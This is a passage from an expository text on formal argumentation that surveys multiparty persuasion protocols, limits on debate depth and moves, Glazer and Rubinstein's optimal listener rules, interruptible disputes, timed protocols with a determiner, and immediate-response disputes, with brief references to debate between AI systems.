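On an online platform, many people may contribute to the same debate at different times without coordinating. Bonzon and Maudet (2011), in *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion*, adapt the relevance rule to this setting. Their agents know the same arguments but disagree about which arguments attack which. The debate concerns a single argument, the issue. Each agent privately checks whether the issue belongs to the grounded extension of their own framework, then joins the group that supports the issue if it does and the group that opposes it if it does not.

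The groups take turns, starting with the opponents. On a shared board, an agent may assert an attack or deny one already there, but may not make the same move twice. An attack holds while more agents have asserted it than have denied it. A move is legal only if it changes the status of the issue on the board in favour of the mover's group. If several agents in a group propose legal moves, a central authority accepts one move. The debate ends when the group whose turn it is has no legal move.

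The result can depend on which move comes first. In one example, three agents oppose the issue *c* and two support it. If an opponent starts by asserting that *b* attacks *c*, the supporters reply that *a* attacks *b*. The opponents deny this, and the supporters have no move left.

An opponent may instead start by asserting that *d* attacks *c*. The supporters reply that *b* attacks *d*, and an opponent answers that *a* attacks *b*. The supporters then cancel the first attack by denying that *d* attacks *c*. To defeat *c*, the opponents would have to cancel the attack on *b* and then assert that *b* attacks *c*. The rule that every move must be relevant forbids both steps, because neither changes the status of *c* by itself. The supporters therefore win, even though the two steps together would defeat *c*.

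In later models, agents choose their moves in other ways. In *Empirical Evaluation of Strategies for Multiparty Argumentative Debates*, by Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues, agents consider the minimal changes to the attacks on the board that would achieve their goals. *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022) gives the issue a graded value, so a move can improve an agent's position without reversing a verdict.

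Bonzon and Maudet also ask when the outcome is settled before the debate begins. An outcome is possible for a group if at least one legal course of the debate leads to it, and necessary if every legal course does. The conditions depend on how much control each group has over individual attacks:

- A group has *constructive control* of an attack if more of its members can assert it than members of the other group can deny it.
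- A group has *destructive control* of an attack if at least as many of its members can deny it as members of the other group can assert it.

The opponents can win if a tree of attacks leading to the issue meets three conditions. They must have constructive control of every attack in the tree that works against the issue. The tree must include every defence that the supporters could establish against those attacks. The opponents must have destructive control of any defence against the arguments at the ends of the branches. If the graph of all attacks that any agent accepts is itself a tree, the opponents are certain to win exactly when these conditions hold.

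In other graphs, the opponents may win without controlling such a tree, because a group can gain control of an attack during the debate. They may also lose despite controlling one, as the example with five agents shows. The attack from *a* on *b* protects *c* when *b* is attacking *c*, but harms *c* when *b* is defending it. Bonzon and Maudet call such an attack a switch. In the example, an opponent uses the switch to remove a defender of *c*, which blocks the opponents' own best attack. Bonzon and Maudet give further conditions under which switches leave the outcome open, but they do not have a complete test for predetermined outcomes.

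The debate may also reach a different verdict from the one obtained by merging the agents' views directly, keeping each attack that a majority accepts. In an example with three agents, the merged framework accepts *c* only because *a* attacks *b*, which attacks *c*. Two agents believe that *a* attacks *b*, but one of them opposes *c* and so has no reason to assert the attack. When the only supporter of *c* asserts it, the third agent denies it, and *c* is rejected. Bonzon and Maudet prove that if no group has both constructive and destructive control of the same attack, at least one course of the debate reaches the merged verdict, though others may not.

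A natural extension would let agents reinforce an attack that their side has already made. Bonzon and Maudet show that reinforcement never gives a group a result it could not have reached otherwise, and that it can be harmful. In an example with six agents, two supporters of the issue assert the same attack, which their group later needs to cancel. The supporters could have cancelled the attack if only one of them had asserted it, but they cannot cancel it after both have, and they lose the debate.

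## Limits on what the players may spend

Under Prakken's repaired protocol, an opponent who keeps attacking side issues must eventually run out of targets, but the players may not have enough time to reach that point. In *The computational value of debate in defeasible reasoning*, Vreeswijk (1995) notes that resources are often too limited to analyze realistic problems exhaustively, and considers how human debaters limit their disputes. The players can agree on limits beforehand, tighten them during the dispute, or break it off.

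Lopez (2007), in *Conclusiones provisionales en un sistema argumentativo*, lists four limits that Vreeswijk proposes to fix in advance: the depth of the dispute, the number of open arguments per player, the number of refutations per player, and the total number of moves. According to Lopez, a fixed depth gives one player an advantage, and a fixed number of moves forces both players to plan their last moves. The other two limits can also favour one side, depending on what counts towards them.

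### Depth

A depth limit caps the number of levels in any line of argument and counterargument. The opening argument is level 1, so the proponent speaks on odd levels and the opponent on even ones. Suppose both players in the dispute about Anna know all the facts from the start, and the dispute is a single chain of five arguments. The proponent cites her calendar, and the opponent replies that Ben did not see her. The proponent then says that Carl saw Ben in town, and the opponent replies that the door log shows Ben coming in. Finally, the proponent says that the log is from another week.

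In a chain of five arguments where each defeats the one before it and nothing defeats the last, the proponent should win. With a limit of two or four arguments, however, the opponent speaks last and wins. With a limit of one or three, the proponent wins, but only because the proponent speaks last. These results would be the same if the opponent had a good answer to the fifth argument, even though the proponent should then lose. If the limit is shorter than the chain, the verdict depends only on whether the limit is odd or even.

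A player who speaks on the last permitted level can use even an attack with an obvious answer, because the other player is not allowed to give that answer. An odd limit therefore favours the proponent, and an even limit favours the opponent.

Because we know which player each limit favours, some verdicts are secure, meaning that they would be the same without a limit. Suppose the players explore every line down to the limit. An odd limit treats the proponent's last arguments as undefeated, which can only help the proponent, so a win for the opponent is secure. Under an even limit, a win for the proponent is secure for the same reason. In Anna's case, no limit below six gives a secure verdict. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest a related check for debates between AI systems. If reversing the order of speakers makes a large difference to the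 debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

A depth limit may also save less effort than it seems to, because it does not restrict the number of lines. If every argument has five possible replies, a dispute six levels deep can contain 5⁵ = 3,125 lines.

### Open arguments, refutations and total moves

A cap on open arguments limits how many unsettled arguments a player can have at once. In a single chain, every argument stays open until the chain ends. If each player may have two open arguments, the proponent uses both on the calendar and Carl, and the opponent uses both on Ben and the door log. The proponent then cannot reply that the log is from another week, and loses. Equal caps always give the opponent the last word in a long enough chain, because the proponent's opening argument counts toward the cap and so the proponent reaches it first.

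The same cap disadvantages an opponent with several independent objections, who may be unable to raise them all at once. Players can exploit it by prolonging an argument they expect to lose, because the other side's arguments on that point count toward the cap until the point is settled. A dispute can still be long, since each settled argument makes room for another.

A cap on refutations counts only attacks on the other side's arguments, so the opening argument does not count toward it. With two refutations each, the opponent again uses Ben and the door log, but the proponent can now use both Carl and the wrong week, and wins. Equal caps on refutations therefore let the proponent make the last move.

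The proponent can exploit this with weak replies. Suppose the opponent attacks with the point about Ben and the proponent gives a poor answer. The opponent uses their second refutation on that answer, and the proponent responds to the point about Ben again with another poor argument. The opponent has no refutations left, so the proponent wins without a good argument. Vreeswijk's rules, as Lopez reports them, forbid a player to refute the same reply twice in the same way. This stops the proponent from repeating the first poor answer but still allows a different one.

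A cap on total moves covers all lines of the dispute together. If the players alternate single moves, an odd total gives the proponent the last move and an even total gives it to the opponent. A player can hold back a strong argument until the other has no move left to answer it.

If some moves do not pass the turn, a player can also change who moves last. In the airbag dialogue, Olga conceded at move 4 that the car had an airbag, kept the turn, and cited the newspaper reports at move 5. Under a limit of five moves, this would have won her the dispute. If she had attacked at move 4 instead, Paul would have had the last move.

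A player can also deliberately waste the opponent's turns without saying anything false. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, the true answer depends on an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which cancel out in the judge's estimate as long as nobody mentions either. When one debater reveals the problem, the other has to spend a turn revealing the fix. A question can be constructed so that one such distraction takes many turns to explain away, and the judge may lose patience before the honest debater finishes.

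### A listener who can hear two arguments

Vreeswijk's limits restrict the players, while the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked how a listener who can hear only a few arguments should decide between them. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), each of five aspects favours one of two answers, and the answer favoured by the majority is correct. For example, the question might be whether education has improved in most of five capital cities, with one aspect for each city.

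The proponent argues for one answer and the opponent for the other. Both know which side every aspect favours, while the listener regards all 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, or states, as equally likely. A player may present only aspects that favour their own side and must prove that they do, so they cannot lie. The listener hears two arguments in total and decides by a rule that the players know in advance. A player who has to speak but has no permitted argument loses.

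The listener makes a mistake in a state if the players' best play leads to the answer that only a minority of aspects support. If best play involves chance, the state counts as a fraction of a mistake, equal to the probability of the wrong answer. Glazer and Rubinstein look for rules that minimize the total number of mistakes over the 32 states.

When only one side speaks and the proponent can win with any two favourable aspects, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two aspects favour the proponent. A better rule puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requires two favourable aspects from the same group. A proponent with three favourable aspects always has two in the same group, so they never lose wrongly. They win wrongly in four states, where the favourable aspects are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

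No rule for one speaker does better. Each acceptable pair causes a mistake in the state where the speaker has only that pair, so five or more pairs cause at least five mistakes. With three pairs, at least two of the ten possible three-aspect majorities contain no acceptable pair, which brings the total to at least five mistakes, and fewer pairs cause even more.

**Both sides speak at once.** Each player presents one aspect without seeing the other's choice. The minimum is now five mistakes. One rule that achieves this arranges the aspects in a circle and lets the opponent win only by naming a neighbour of the proponent's aspect. Suppose only aspects 1 and 2 favour the proponent. The opponent can beat aspect 1 with 5 and aspect 2 with 3, but has to guess which one the proponent will choose, so the wrong side wins half the time. The same happens in nine other states, which makes five mistakes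 in total.

When the proponent presents one aspect and the opponent then replies with another, the minimum number of mistakes falls to three. The following rule achieves this minimum.

| Proponent opens with | Opponent wins by replying with | Proponent is sure to win if these favour them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
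| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The proponent wrongly wins if only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour them. They wrongly lose if only 1, 3 and 5 favour them, because the opponent then has a winning reply to each. In the other 29 states, the listener chooses correctly.

The last column also shows why three is the minimum. Any rule gives at most five such winning sets, one for each opening. A set with a single aspect would cause five mistakes by itself. A set of two causes one mistake and covers three of the ten possible three-aspect majorities. A set of three causes no mistake but covers only one majority. The possibilities are then as follows:

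- With no sets of two, at least five majorities are uncovered, which makes five mistakes.
- With one, at least three are uncovered, which makes four mistakes in total.
- With two, at least one is uncovered, which makes three in total.
- With three or more, these sets alone cause at least three mistakes.

| Who speaks | Fewest mistakes in 32 states | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One side, two arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
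| Both at once, one argument each | 5 | 15.6% |
| One after the other, one argument each | 3 | 9.4% |

Taking turns does not produce this improvement unless the listener also changes which replies succeed. If the players alternate under the circle rule, the opponent no longer has to guess, but the proponent now loses wrongly whenever they have exactly three favourable aspects that are not consecutive. There are five such states, so the total is still five mistakes.

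### Why a reply's force depends on the argument it answers

All the aspects carry equal weight and are independent of one another, yet the rule in the table does not treat all replies as equally good. It also violates what Glazer and Rubinstein call the debate consistency principle, under which exactly one argument in each pair wins against the other, whichever comes first. Neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a winning reply to the other, and Blanchenay (2010) notes in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that aspects 4 and 5 defeat each other.

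The listener also learns from the replies the opponent did not make. Suppose the proponent opens with aspect 1. The opponent would answer with 2 if they could, so if they answer with 3, the listener can infer that 2 favours the proponent. Aspects 1 and 2 then favour the proponent, 3 favours the opponent, and 4 and 5 are unknown. The proponent has a majority in three of the four remaining states, so the listener should side with them.

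If the opponent answers with 2, the listener can infer more than that aspect 2 favours the opponent. If the proponent had an aspect with no winning reply, they would have opened with it. Five states are consistent with this opening and reply, and the proponent has a majority in only one of them. Aspects 2 and 3 therefore lead to opposite verdicts as replies to 1, although each proves only that one aspect favours the opponent.

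Every optimal rule violates the principle, which would require ten successful replies, one for each pair of aspects. A winning set of two aspects allows one successful reply and a set of three allows two, and no rule with only three mistakes has more than eight in total.

The table can be read as a graph of attacks. For example, 2 attacks 1, and 4 and 5 attack each other. Unlike in Dung's frameworks, where the attacks are given before the dispute starts, the listener here sets them so as to learn as much as possible from the players' choices.

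Glazer and Rubinstein also asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies they would find most persuasive. In one question, someone cites falling educational standards in Bangkok, and the student can reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opening argument was about Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In another question, about television schedules, 69% of 58 students thought a report on Tuesday was better answered by one on Wednesday than by one on Thursday. These are small surveys about imaginary debates, but they suggest people take a distant reply as a sign that the speaker had no closer one.

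But people would not use anything like the optimal rule. Glazer and Rubinstein's later *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* examines rules that use only simple relations between aspects. The minimum number of mistakes rises to five if the aspects are arranged in a line and the rule can refer only to neighbours, to seven if it can refer only to two groups, of three and two aspects, and to ten if it can refer only to whether one aspect ranks above another. Grouping works better with one speaker, because the rule that requires two aspects from the same group leads to only four mistakes. The advantage of alternating therefore depends on rules that are hard to put into words.

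If the players expect the listener to follow the optimal rule, the listener has no reason to abandon it after hearing the arguments. But other expectations can be self-sustaining too. Suppose the proponent always presents the first aspect that favours them, and the opponent answers with the next aspect that favours the opponent. The listener treats the skipped aspects as favouring the other side, adds up the known aspects on each side, and gives ties to the proponent. Nobody has a reason to behave differently, yet this arrangement produces seven mistakes. Announcing a good rule in advance can therefore matter even if the listener would follow it willingly.

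### Beyond five aspects

With three aspects, a listener who can hear two arguments needs only one speaker to avoid mistakes, because two favourable aspects are a majority. The same is true with five aspects and three arguments. Comparing procedures is therefore interesting only if the cap on arguments is too low for anyone to prove a majority.

Alternating still helps with seven aspects. Under one rule, the aspects are arranged in a circle, and the opponent wins by replying with the aspect one or three places further round. If the proponent opens with 1, the winning replies are 2 and 4. This rule makes 14 mistakes in 128 states, an error rate of 10.9%. In seven of these states, the proponent wins with only three favourable aspects, and in the other seven the proponent loses with four. A one-speaker rule that requires two aspects from the same group, with groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7},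 makes 28 mistakes.

*Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, studies the one-speaker case for larger numbers of aspects and leaves alternating debates for later work. In one experiment with 21 aspects, the speaker had to present three from the same group. The best rules had error rates of 36% with five groups and 21% with seven. With five groups, a speaker who has a majority can always meet this requirement, so all the errors favour the speaker. With seven groups of three, some speakers with a majority lose, but far fewer win without one. A randomly generated rule reduced the error rate to 8%, but it had about 100,000 acceptable combinations of nine aspects each.

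A low cap does less harm when the evidence is lopsided, but it can still hide the imbalance. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine two economists who disagree about whether past minimum wage increases raised productivity. One has 32 supporting examples and the other has eight, but a politician has time to check only four from each. Since both can supply four, the examples alone do not show who has more.

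The politician can measure the difference by preferring arbitrarily chosen sets of examples. The stronger side can form 35,960 different sets of four examples, and the weaker side only 70. Suppose the politician marks about 0.45% of all possible sets at random and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. The stronger side will have around 160 marked sets, while the weaker side will usually have none. If both present marked sets, a table drawn up at random beforehand decides the winner. If the stronger side knows which examples the weaker side has, it can almost always find a set that beats anything the weaker side might present. The politician then chooses correctly more than 99.99% of the time.

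If the economists do not know each other's examples, the politician can rank all the possible sets at random and choose whoever presents the highest-ranked one. The probability of a mistake is then 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%. But if one side has three arguments, the other has two, and each presents one, the same method gives the wrong result 40% of the time. In Glazer and Rubinstein's setting, 20 of the 32 states have this three-to-two split. Such rules can also be impractical. The table for marked sets would have about 65 million rows and as many columns if written out in full, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given debate has a rule that never gives the wrong result.

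The majority question is also fairly easy to judge from partial evidence, because each aspect makes one answer more likely. In Kovařík and Carey's model, each debater can reveal *N* features of the world. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal them all, and the debate leads to the truth. If it depends on *N* + 1, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features are present, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last feature is revealed. Kovařík and Carey's judge also takes the evidence at face value, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's listener gets much of their accuracy from considering why a debater chose it.

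Alternating can also help the wrong side. Blanchenay describes a model by Levy and Razin in which two sides bid for two slots of a listener's attention. One side has a simple proposal that needs one slot to explain, and the other has a complicated proposal that needs two. The simple proposal always wins if the sides bid for the slots one at a time, but only three times in four if they bid for both at once. The complicated proposal wins more often when there are more than three slots and the listener is likely enough to prefer it after understanding both, especially if the bidding is sequential.

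Glazer and Rubinstein's minimum of three mistakes depends heavily on what counts as a move. They give two ways to remove all mistakes without letting the listener check more facts:

- **Allow concessions.** With the aspects in a circle, the proponent may claim aspect *i* or concede it. After a claim, the opponent has to prove that *i* + 1 or *i* + 2 favours them. After a concession, they have to prove this of *i* − 1, *i* + 1 or *i* + 2. The proponent can win only if three aspects favour them, and a proponent who has three can always find a winning move.
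- **Allow unproven claims.** The proponent lists three aspects as favourable, and the opponent wins only by proving that one of them is not. A proponent with a majority can give a true list, while one without a majority has to include a false claim.

The second method is efficient because the listener has to check only the claim that the opponent disputes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, apply the same idea to much larger questions. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other accepts it or points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. If the computation is a circuit of *s* simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only the location of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs, which total log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. One debater must still write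 out about a million results, and the other must be able to find any error among them.

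## Ending a dispute early and reading a verdict

A dispute between a proponent and an opponent ends when the player whose turn it is has no legal move, one side concedes, a budget set in advance runs out, or someone breaks the dispute off. How much the verdict is worth depends partly on which of these happened.

The verdict is most secure when a player has no legal move left under rules such as those of Prakken's repaired protocol, because no available attack could then change the result.

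A concession gives a weaker result because the loser may have given up too soon. Paul lost the airbag dialogue by retracting his claim that his car was safe, although he could have replied that people can drive a fast car slowly. Prakken's general requirement for persuasion dialogues, that the winner has not changed position, does not exclude such cases. It means that a winning proponent must still be committed to the claim and a winning opponent must not have become committed to it.

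When a budget runs out or someone breaks off the dispute, a player may still have good replies to make. The players can plan for a budget, but breaking off may surprise one of them and suit the other. Krabbe (2007), in *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*, recalls that he and his brother used to end arguments by stating an opinion and shouting "Bang!". Whoever remembered to do this first won. This proved too easy, so they extended the formula until it read "Bang! Stop it! Period! No alterations!", which was harder to remember in the heat of a dispute.

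For more serious discussions, Krabbe proposes that either player may suggest concluding at any time, but incurs a small fine if the other refuses. The discussion also concludes if both players pass in consecutive turns. Both then count as having had their say, and any challenged statement that its speaker has not successfully defended counts as successfully attacked. This guarantees a result once the players agree to conclude. But a losing player can refuse, and Krabbe acknowledges that the players may never reach a conclusion and may reopen the discussion if they do, so his proposal does little to help someone who needs an answer by a deadline.

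### Conditions for an interruptible procedure

Vreeswijk wanted disputes to give a useful answer even if someone interrupted them. According to Lopez, he took his conditions from Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), which describes a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Someone behind a partition puts the objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot has plenty of time for some and very little for others. The longer it analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A procedure that gives no answer until it finishes does badly here, because the time available varies so much.

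Dean and Boddy therefore recommend anytime algorithms, which can pause and resume with negligible overhead, return some answer whenever they stop, and give answers that improve in a well-behaved manner with time. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, says they are useful where computing the optimal answer is not feasible or not economically desirable. Both reasons can apply to disputes. Vreeswijk, in *Approximate defeasible reasoning*, shows that deciding whether an argument remains undefeated is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every large case.

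For disputes, Vreeswijk's conditions are as follows:

- The players can pause the dispute and resume it later.
- The dispute gives an answer immediately when they pause.
- This answer is not arbitrary, but a meaningful approximation of the final result.

When a dispute is stopped early, it is hard to show that the answer at that point approximates the final result. Pausing is easy if it happens only between complete moves, and so is giving an immediate answer, since an empty one would do.

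This requirement also differs from Dean and Boddy's requirement that answers improve. In their main analysis, the value of the robot's answer never falls as the robot keeps deliberating. The verdict of a dispute, however, can get worse as well as better. In the earlier chain of five arguments about Anna, for example, the verdict changed with every argument.

### Five rules for open arguments

Vreeswijk sorts the arguments in an interrupted dispute into three groups. An argument is *established* if the dispute has definitively settled it in its speaker's favour, *refuted* if it has definitively settled it against the speaker, and *open* if it is still unsettled. Anyone reading the verdict should accept the established arguments and reject the refuted ones. They must also provisionally accept or reject each open argument, which requires a further rule.

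Suppose the dispute about Anna goes as follows, and each argument defeats the one it answers.

1. **Proponent:** Anna was at work on Monday, because her calendar says so.
2. **Opponent:** The calendar proves nothing, because she often forgets to update it.
3. **Proponent:** She did not forget this time, because the calendar shows that she edited Monday's entry that evening.
4. **Opponent,** who has no answer to this and attacks argument 1 again: She was not at work, because Ben was there and did not see her.
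5. **Proponent:** Ben was not there, because Carl saw him in town.
6. **Opponent:** Carl is mistaken, because the door log shows Ben coming in.

If someone interrupts the dispute here, argument 3 is established and argument 2 is refuted. The other four are open. Vreeswijk gives five example rules for dealing with them.

| Rule | Open arguments accepted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all open arguments | 1, 4, 5, 6 | Anna was at work, and she was not |
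| Accept the proponent's | 1, 5 | Anna was at work |
| Accept those of the side without the burden of proof | 4, 6 | Anna was not at work |
| Accept those that have survived enough attacks (here, one) | 1 | Anna was at work |
| Accept none | None | No conclusion about Anna |

Accepting everything is the most credulous approach and leads to a contradiction here, because both players have open arguments.

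Only the proponent's open arguments are accepted, because the proponent has put forward and defended a claim and so deserves the benefit of the doubt. Under this rule, the proponent wins any interrupted dispute in which the opening argument is still open. A proponent with a weak case therefore has an incentive to prolong the dispute until someone interrupts it.

In Vreeswijk's account, the burden of proof always lies with the player who has to attack next. Nobody has answered the point about the door log, so the burden is on the proponent, and we accept the opponent's open arguments. When the open arguments form a single line, as they do here, this rule gives the same verdict as Prakken's current opinion. The rule favours whoever spoke last, so a player who can choose when to interrupt benefits from doing so right after making an argument.

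The rule about surviving attacks accepts argument 1 because the attack on the calendar failed. It does not accept arguments 4 and 5, which each face an attack that is still open, or argument 6, which nobody has attacked. If an argument had to survive two attacks, the rule would accept none of the four. Lopez objects that new information may still defeat an argument that has survived several attacks. The rule also gives as much credit for surviving a poor attack as for surviving a good one, so a weak objection may strengthen the proponent's position.

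The most sceptical rule is to accept no open arguments, which leaves only the conclusion that Anna did not forget to update her calendar. In Vreeswijk's scheme, we provisionally reject every open argument that we do not accept, so a sceptic rejects both the evidence that Anna was at work and the evidence that she was not. This differs slightly from suspending judgement.

### Counting mistaken verdicts

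Vreeswijk evaluates such rules by how many open arguments they lead us to wrongly accept or reject. An open argument is *wrongly accepted* if we accept it and a continuation of the dispute refutes it, and *wrongly rejected* if we reject it and a continuation establishes it. A procedure that produces few of these mistakes approximates the final result well.

The dispute about Anna might continue in two ways. The proponent may reply that the door log is from another week, and the opponent may have nothing to add. This refutes arguments 4 and 6 and establishes 1 and 5. Or the proponent may have no further argument, which establishes 4 and 6 and refutes 1 and 5. The number of mistakes is then as follows.

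| Rule | If the log is from another week | If the proponent has no further argument |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all open arguments | 2 | 2 |
| Accept the proponent's | 0 | 4 |
| Accept those of the side without the burden of proof | 4 | 0 |
| Accept those that have survived an attack | 1 | 3 |
| Accept none | 2 | 2 |

Each row adds up to four, because every open argument is established in one continuation and refuted in the other. On this measure, someone who considers the two continuations equally likely has no reason to prefer one rule over another. To prefer one, they would need to know something about the door log that neither player has mentioned.

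Counting mistakes also gives every argument the same weight, although most people who interrupt a dispute want to know about the opening claim. The credulous rule, which accepts all the open arguments, and the sceptical rule, which accepts none, both lead to two mistakes in either continuation. But only the credulous rule is right about argument 1 if the log is from another week, and only the sceptical rule is right about it if the proponent has nothing more to say.

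### Lopez's objection

Vreeswijk holds that how a dispute develops indicates its conclusion. His formal statement, as Lopez reports it, concerns a dispute that runs to completion. The arguments accepted after each move approximate those established at the end, although the approximation does not improve steadily.

Lopez replies that nothing guarantees this when a dispute is actually interrupted. The arguments are defeasible, so the next piece of information may overturn any provisional conclusion. Counting mistakes does not help, because we can find them only by continuing the dispute, and people interrupt disputes because they lack the time to continue. Lopez adds that the system has no criterion for choosing between a credulous and a sceptical attitude to open arguments.

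Two continuations may also contradict each other, as they do in Anna's case, and this causes a problem for the definition of a mistake. As Lopez quotes it, an argument is wrongly accepted if *some* continuation refutes it, and wrongly rejected if some continuation establishes it. If both continuations are possible, all four open arguments count as mistakes under every rule. The table avoids this only by considering one continuation at a time.

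The formal statement is also weaker than it seems. When a dispute is complete, no arguments are open, so the accepted arguments are the established ones. This is true whichever rule we used for open arguments, even if we tossed a coin for each one. We therefore can't infer how close the list was to correct halfway through from the fact that it is correct at the end.

Lopez also objects that allowing an interruption after any complete move can favour one side. Lopez therefore suggests counting a longer exchange as one complete move. In this exchange, the proponent gives an argument, the opponent may refute it and the proponent may answer. This still does not make the interruption neutral, because under the burden-of-proof rule a proponent who always had an answer would be ahead at every permitted stopping point.

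Part of Vreeswijk's claim holds despite these objections. If the players add no information, and an argument is settled only after they have tried everything they have against it, its status will not change later. Lopez accepts that the settled arguments may give some indication of the result, but points out that they don't resolve the open ones. In Anna's case, the settled part of the dispute concerns only whether she updated her calendar. Still, separating the settled arguments from the open ones shows which questions remain, and there cannot be more mistakes than open arguments.

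An early verdict could also be reliable on average without being guaranteed in any particular case. Dean and Boddy assume that a longer look makes the robot more likely to classify an object correctly, but it could still be wrong about the next one. One could support a similar claim about disputes by running many of them to completion and checking how often the verdict at an earlier point matched the final one. Lopez's objection does not rule this out, but the rules of the dispute alone cannot show how often the verdicts match. Lopez is willing to accept provisional conclusions for practical purposes and denies only that the theory justifies them.

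*The computational value of debate in defeasible reasoning* aims to show that debate is the most efficient way to argue with limited resources. This could be true even if interrupted debates are often wrong, since other procedures might be wrong more often.

### A protocol with a deadline

Another approach is to make the deadline part of the protocol and appoint someone to announce the winner. Rescher's theory of disputation already gave this role to a determiner, and Gerhard Brewka turned the theory into a formal protocol in 2001. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006), in *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol*, added time limits and wrote the rules in a language that a computer can execute. They wanted software agents to use the protocol, and without a time limit, an agent waiting for a message cannot tell whether the other side has finished.

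The proponent opens with the disputed claim, and the players then take turns of a fixed length. They may claim, concede, deny or retract statements, and they accept whatever follows from the statements they currently hold. When the total time has run out, the determiner declares a winner according to these rules:

- If both players accept the disputed claim, the proponent must win.
- If the proponent no longer accepts it, the opponent must win.
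- If only the proponent accepts it, the determiner may choose either player.

If the players still disagree at the deadline, the determiner declares a winner, but the protocol does not specify which player it should be. In Rescher's theory, the determiner decides such cases by how plausible the proponent's claims are, counting only those the opponent has not conceded. Artikis and colleagues prove that the result is fair whenever the determiner has no unfulfilled obligation at the end. However, they count every unresolved dispute as fair, so the theorem gives no assurance about the determiner's choice in these cases.

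In the protocol, a move is *proper* if it fits what the players currently hold. For example, a player cannot properly retract a statement they do not hold, or claim one they already do. After the opening claim, a player's move is *timely* if it is that player's turn. A proper move made out of turn still takes effect unless another participant objects before anything else happens. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings, similarly allows anything until a member objects. So if nobody objects, a player's argument may count even if it comes after their time is up, and the determiner's declaration of a winner may count even if it comes too early.

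Artikis and colleagues limit how many objectionable moves each participant can make. In one version, a player who exceeds the limit can no longer win an unresolved dispute if the other player has kept to the rules and objects to the declaration, so conduct may affect the verdict when the arguments have not settled it.

### Silence as consent

A player may also run out of time before responding to a claim. The protocol records the claim as *unconfirmed* for that player until they concede or deny it. Under an optional rule that silence implies consent, the player counts as accepting all unconfirmed claims and whatever follows from them. Mackenzie's dialogue system applies the same principle to the unstated links in an argument.

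In a sample run, the proponent claims *q* and, under the rule, is already winning before the opponent has had a turn, because the opponent has not denied *q*. Without the rule, nobody would be winning at this point. The opponent denies *q* on the next turn, and the dispute becomes unresolved.

Treating silence as consent gives a definite status to claims that would otherwise remain unsettled when time runs out. Inferring agreement from silence is reasonable if the player had a chance to object and chose not to. In the discussion model Krabbe analyzes, unchallenged premises also count in favour of the player defending a claim, but only if the other player has had every opportunity to challenge them. The protocol of Artikis and colleagues does not include this condition.

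The verdict can therefore depend on who has the last turn. In the sample run, each player has three turns and the proponent starts, so the opponent can always respond to the proponent's final claims. If the proponent spoke last, they could get around an earlier denial by adding something to the claim. Suppose the opponent has denied that Anna was at work on Monday, and in the last turn the proponent claims that she was at work on Monday and it was raining. The opponent has no turn left to deny this, so they count as accepting both the claim and the conclusion that Anna was at work. The determiner must then declare the proponent the winner.

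A player can also prevent the other from speaking. To keep their experiments small, Artikis and colleagues allow at most two moves in each turn, including any that other participants make out of turn. During the opponent's turn, a quick proponent could use up both moves by repeating the opening claim twice. Repeating a claim is improper and doesn't change what the players hold, so an objection would achieve nothing. The rules as specified also permit the repetition. If the proponent did this in all three of the opponent's turns, the opponent could never deny the claim, and the determiner would have to treat the opponent's silence as consent.

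Artikis and colleagues note that a designer could forbid repeated improper claims. Giving each player a separate allowance of moves would also stop the proponent from using up the opponent's turn, but it would not help an opponent who has no turn left. The protocol could prevent both tactics by treating silence as consent only if the player had time to respond and a legal move to respond with.

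## How many moves a dispute needs

A deadline is fair only if it leaves the players enough moves to finish. In 2000, Vreeswijk and Prakken outlined a kind of dispute that always ends if there are finitely many arguments, but they explained it mostly through examples. Dunne and Bench-Capon gave it exact rules in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (2001) and asked how many moves it takes to reach a result. Dunne's *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* (2009) includes the fuller version that he and Bench-Capon published in 2003.

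A short dispute is enough to show that a claim is defensible, meaning that it belongs to at least one admissible set. But even the shortest dispute showing that a claim is not defensible may be far too long to finish.

### The record and the three moves

These immediate-response disputes, or TPI-disputes, test for credulous acceptance. The proponent tries to build an admissible set containing the claim, and the opponent tries to show that no such set exists. Both players know the whole framework from the start. The opponent moves first. After each move, the record of the dispute contains six items.

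| Part of the record | What it contains | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute tree | The arguments played so far, each linked to the one it attacks | The claim |
| Current argument | The latest argument played | The claim |
| Available to the proponent | Unused arguments that do not conflict with the proponent's commitments | Everything except the claim, its attackers and its targets |
| Available to the opponent | Unused arguments that the proponent's commitments do not attack | Everything except the claim and its targets |
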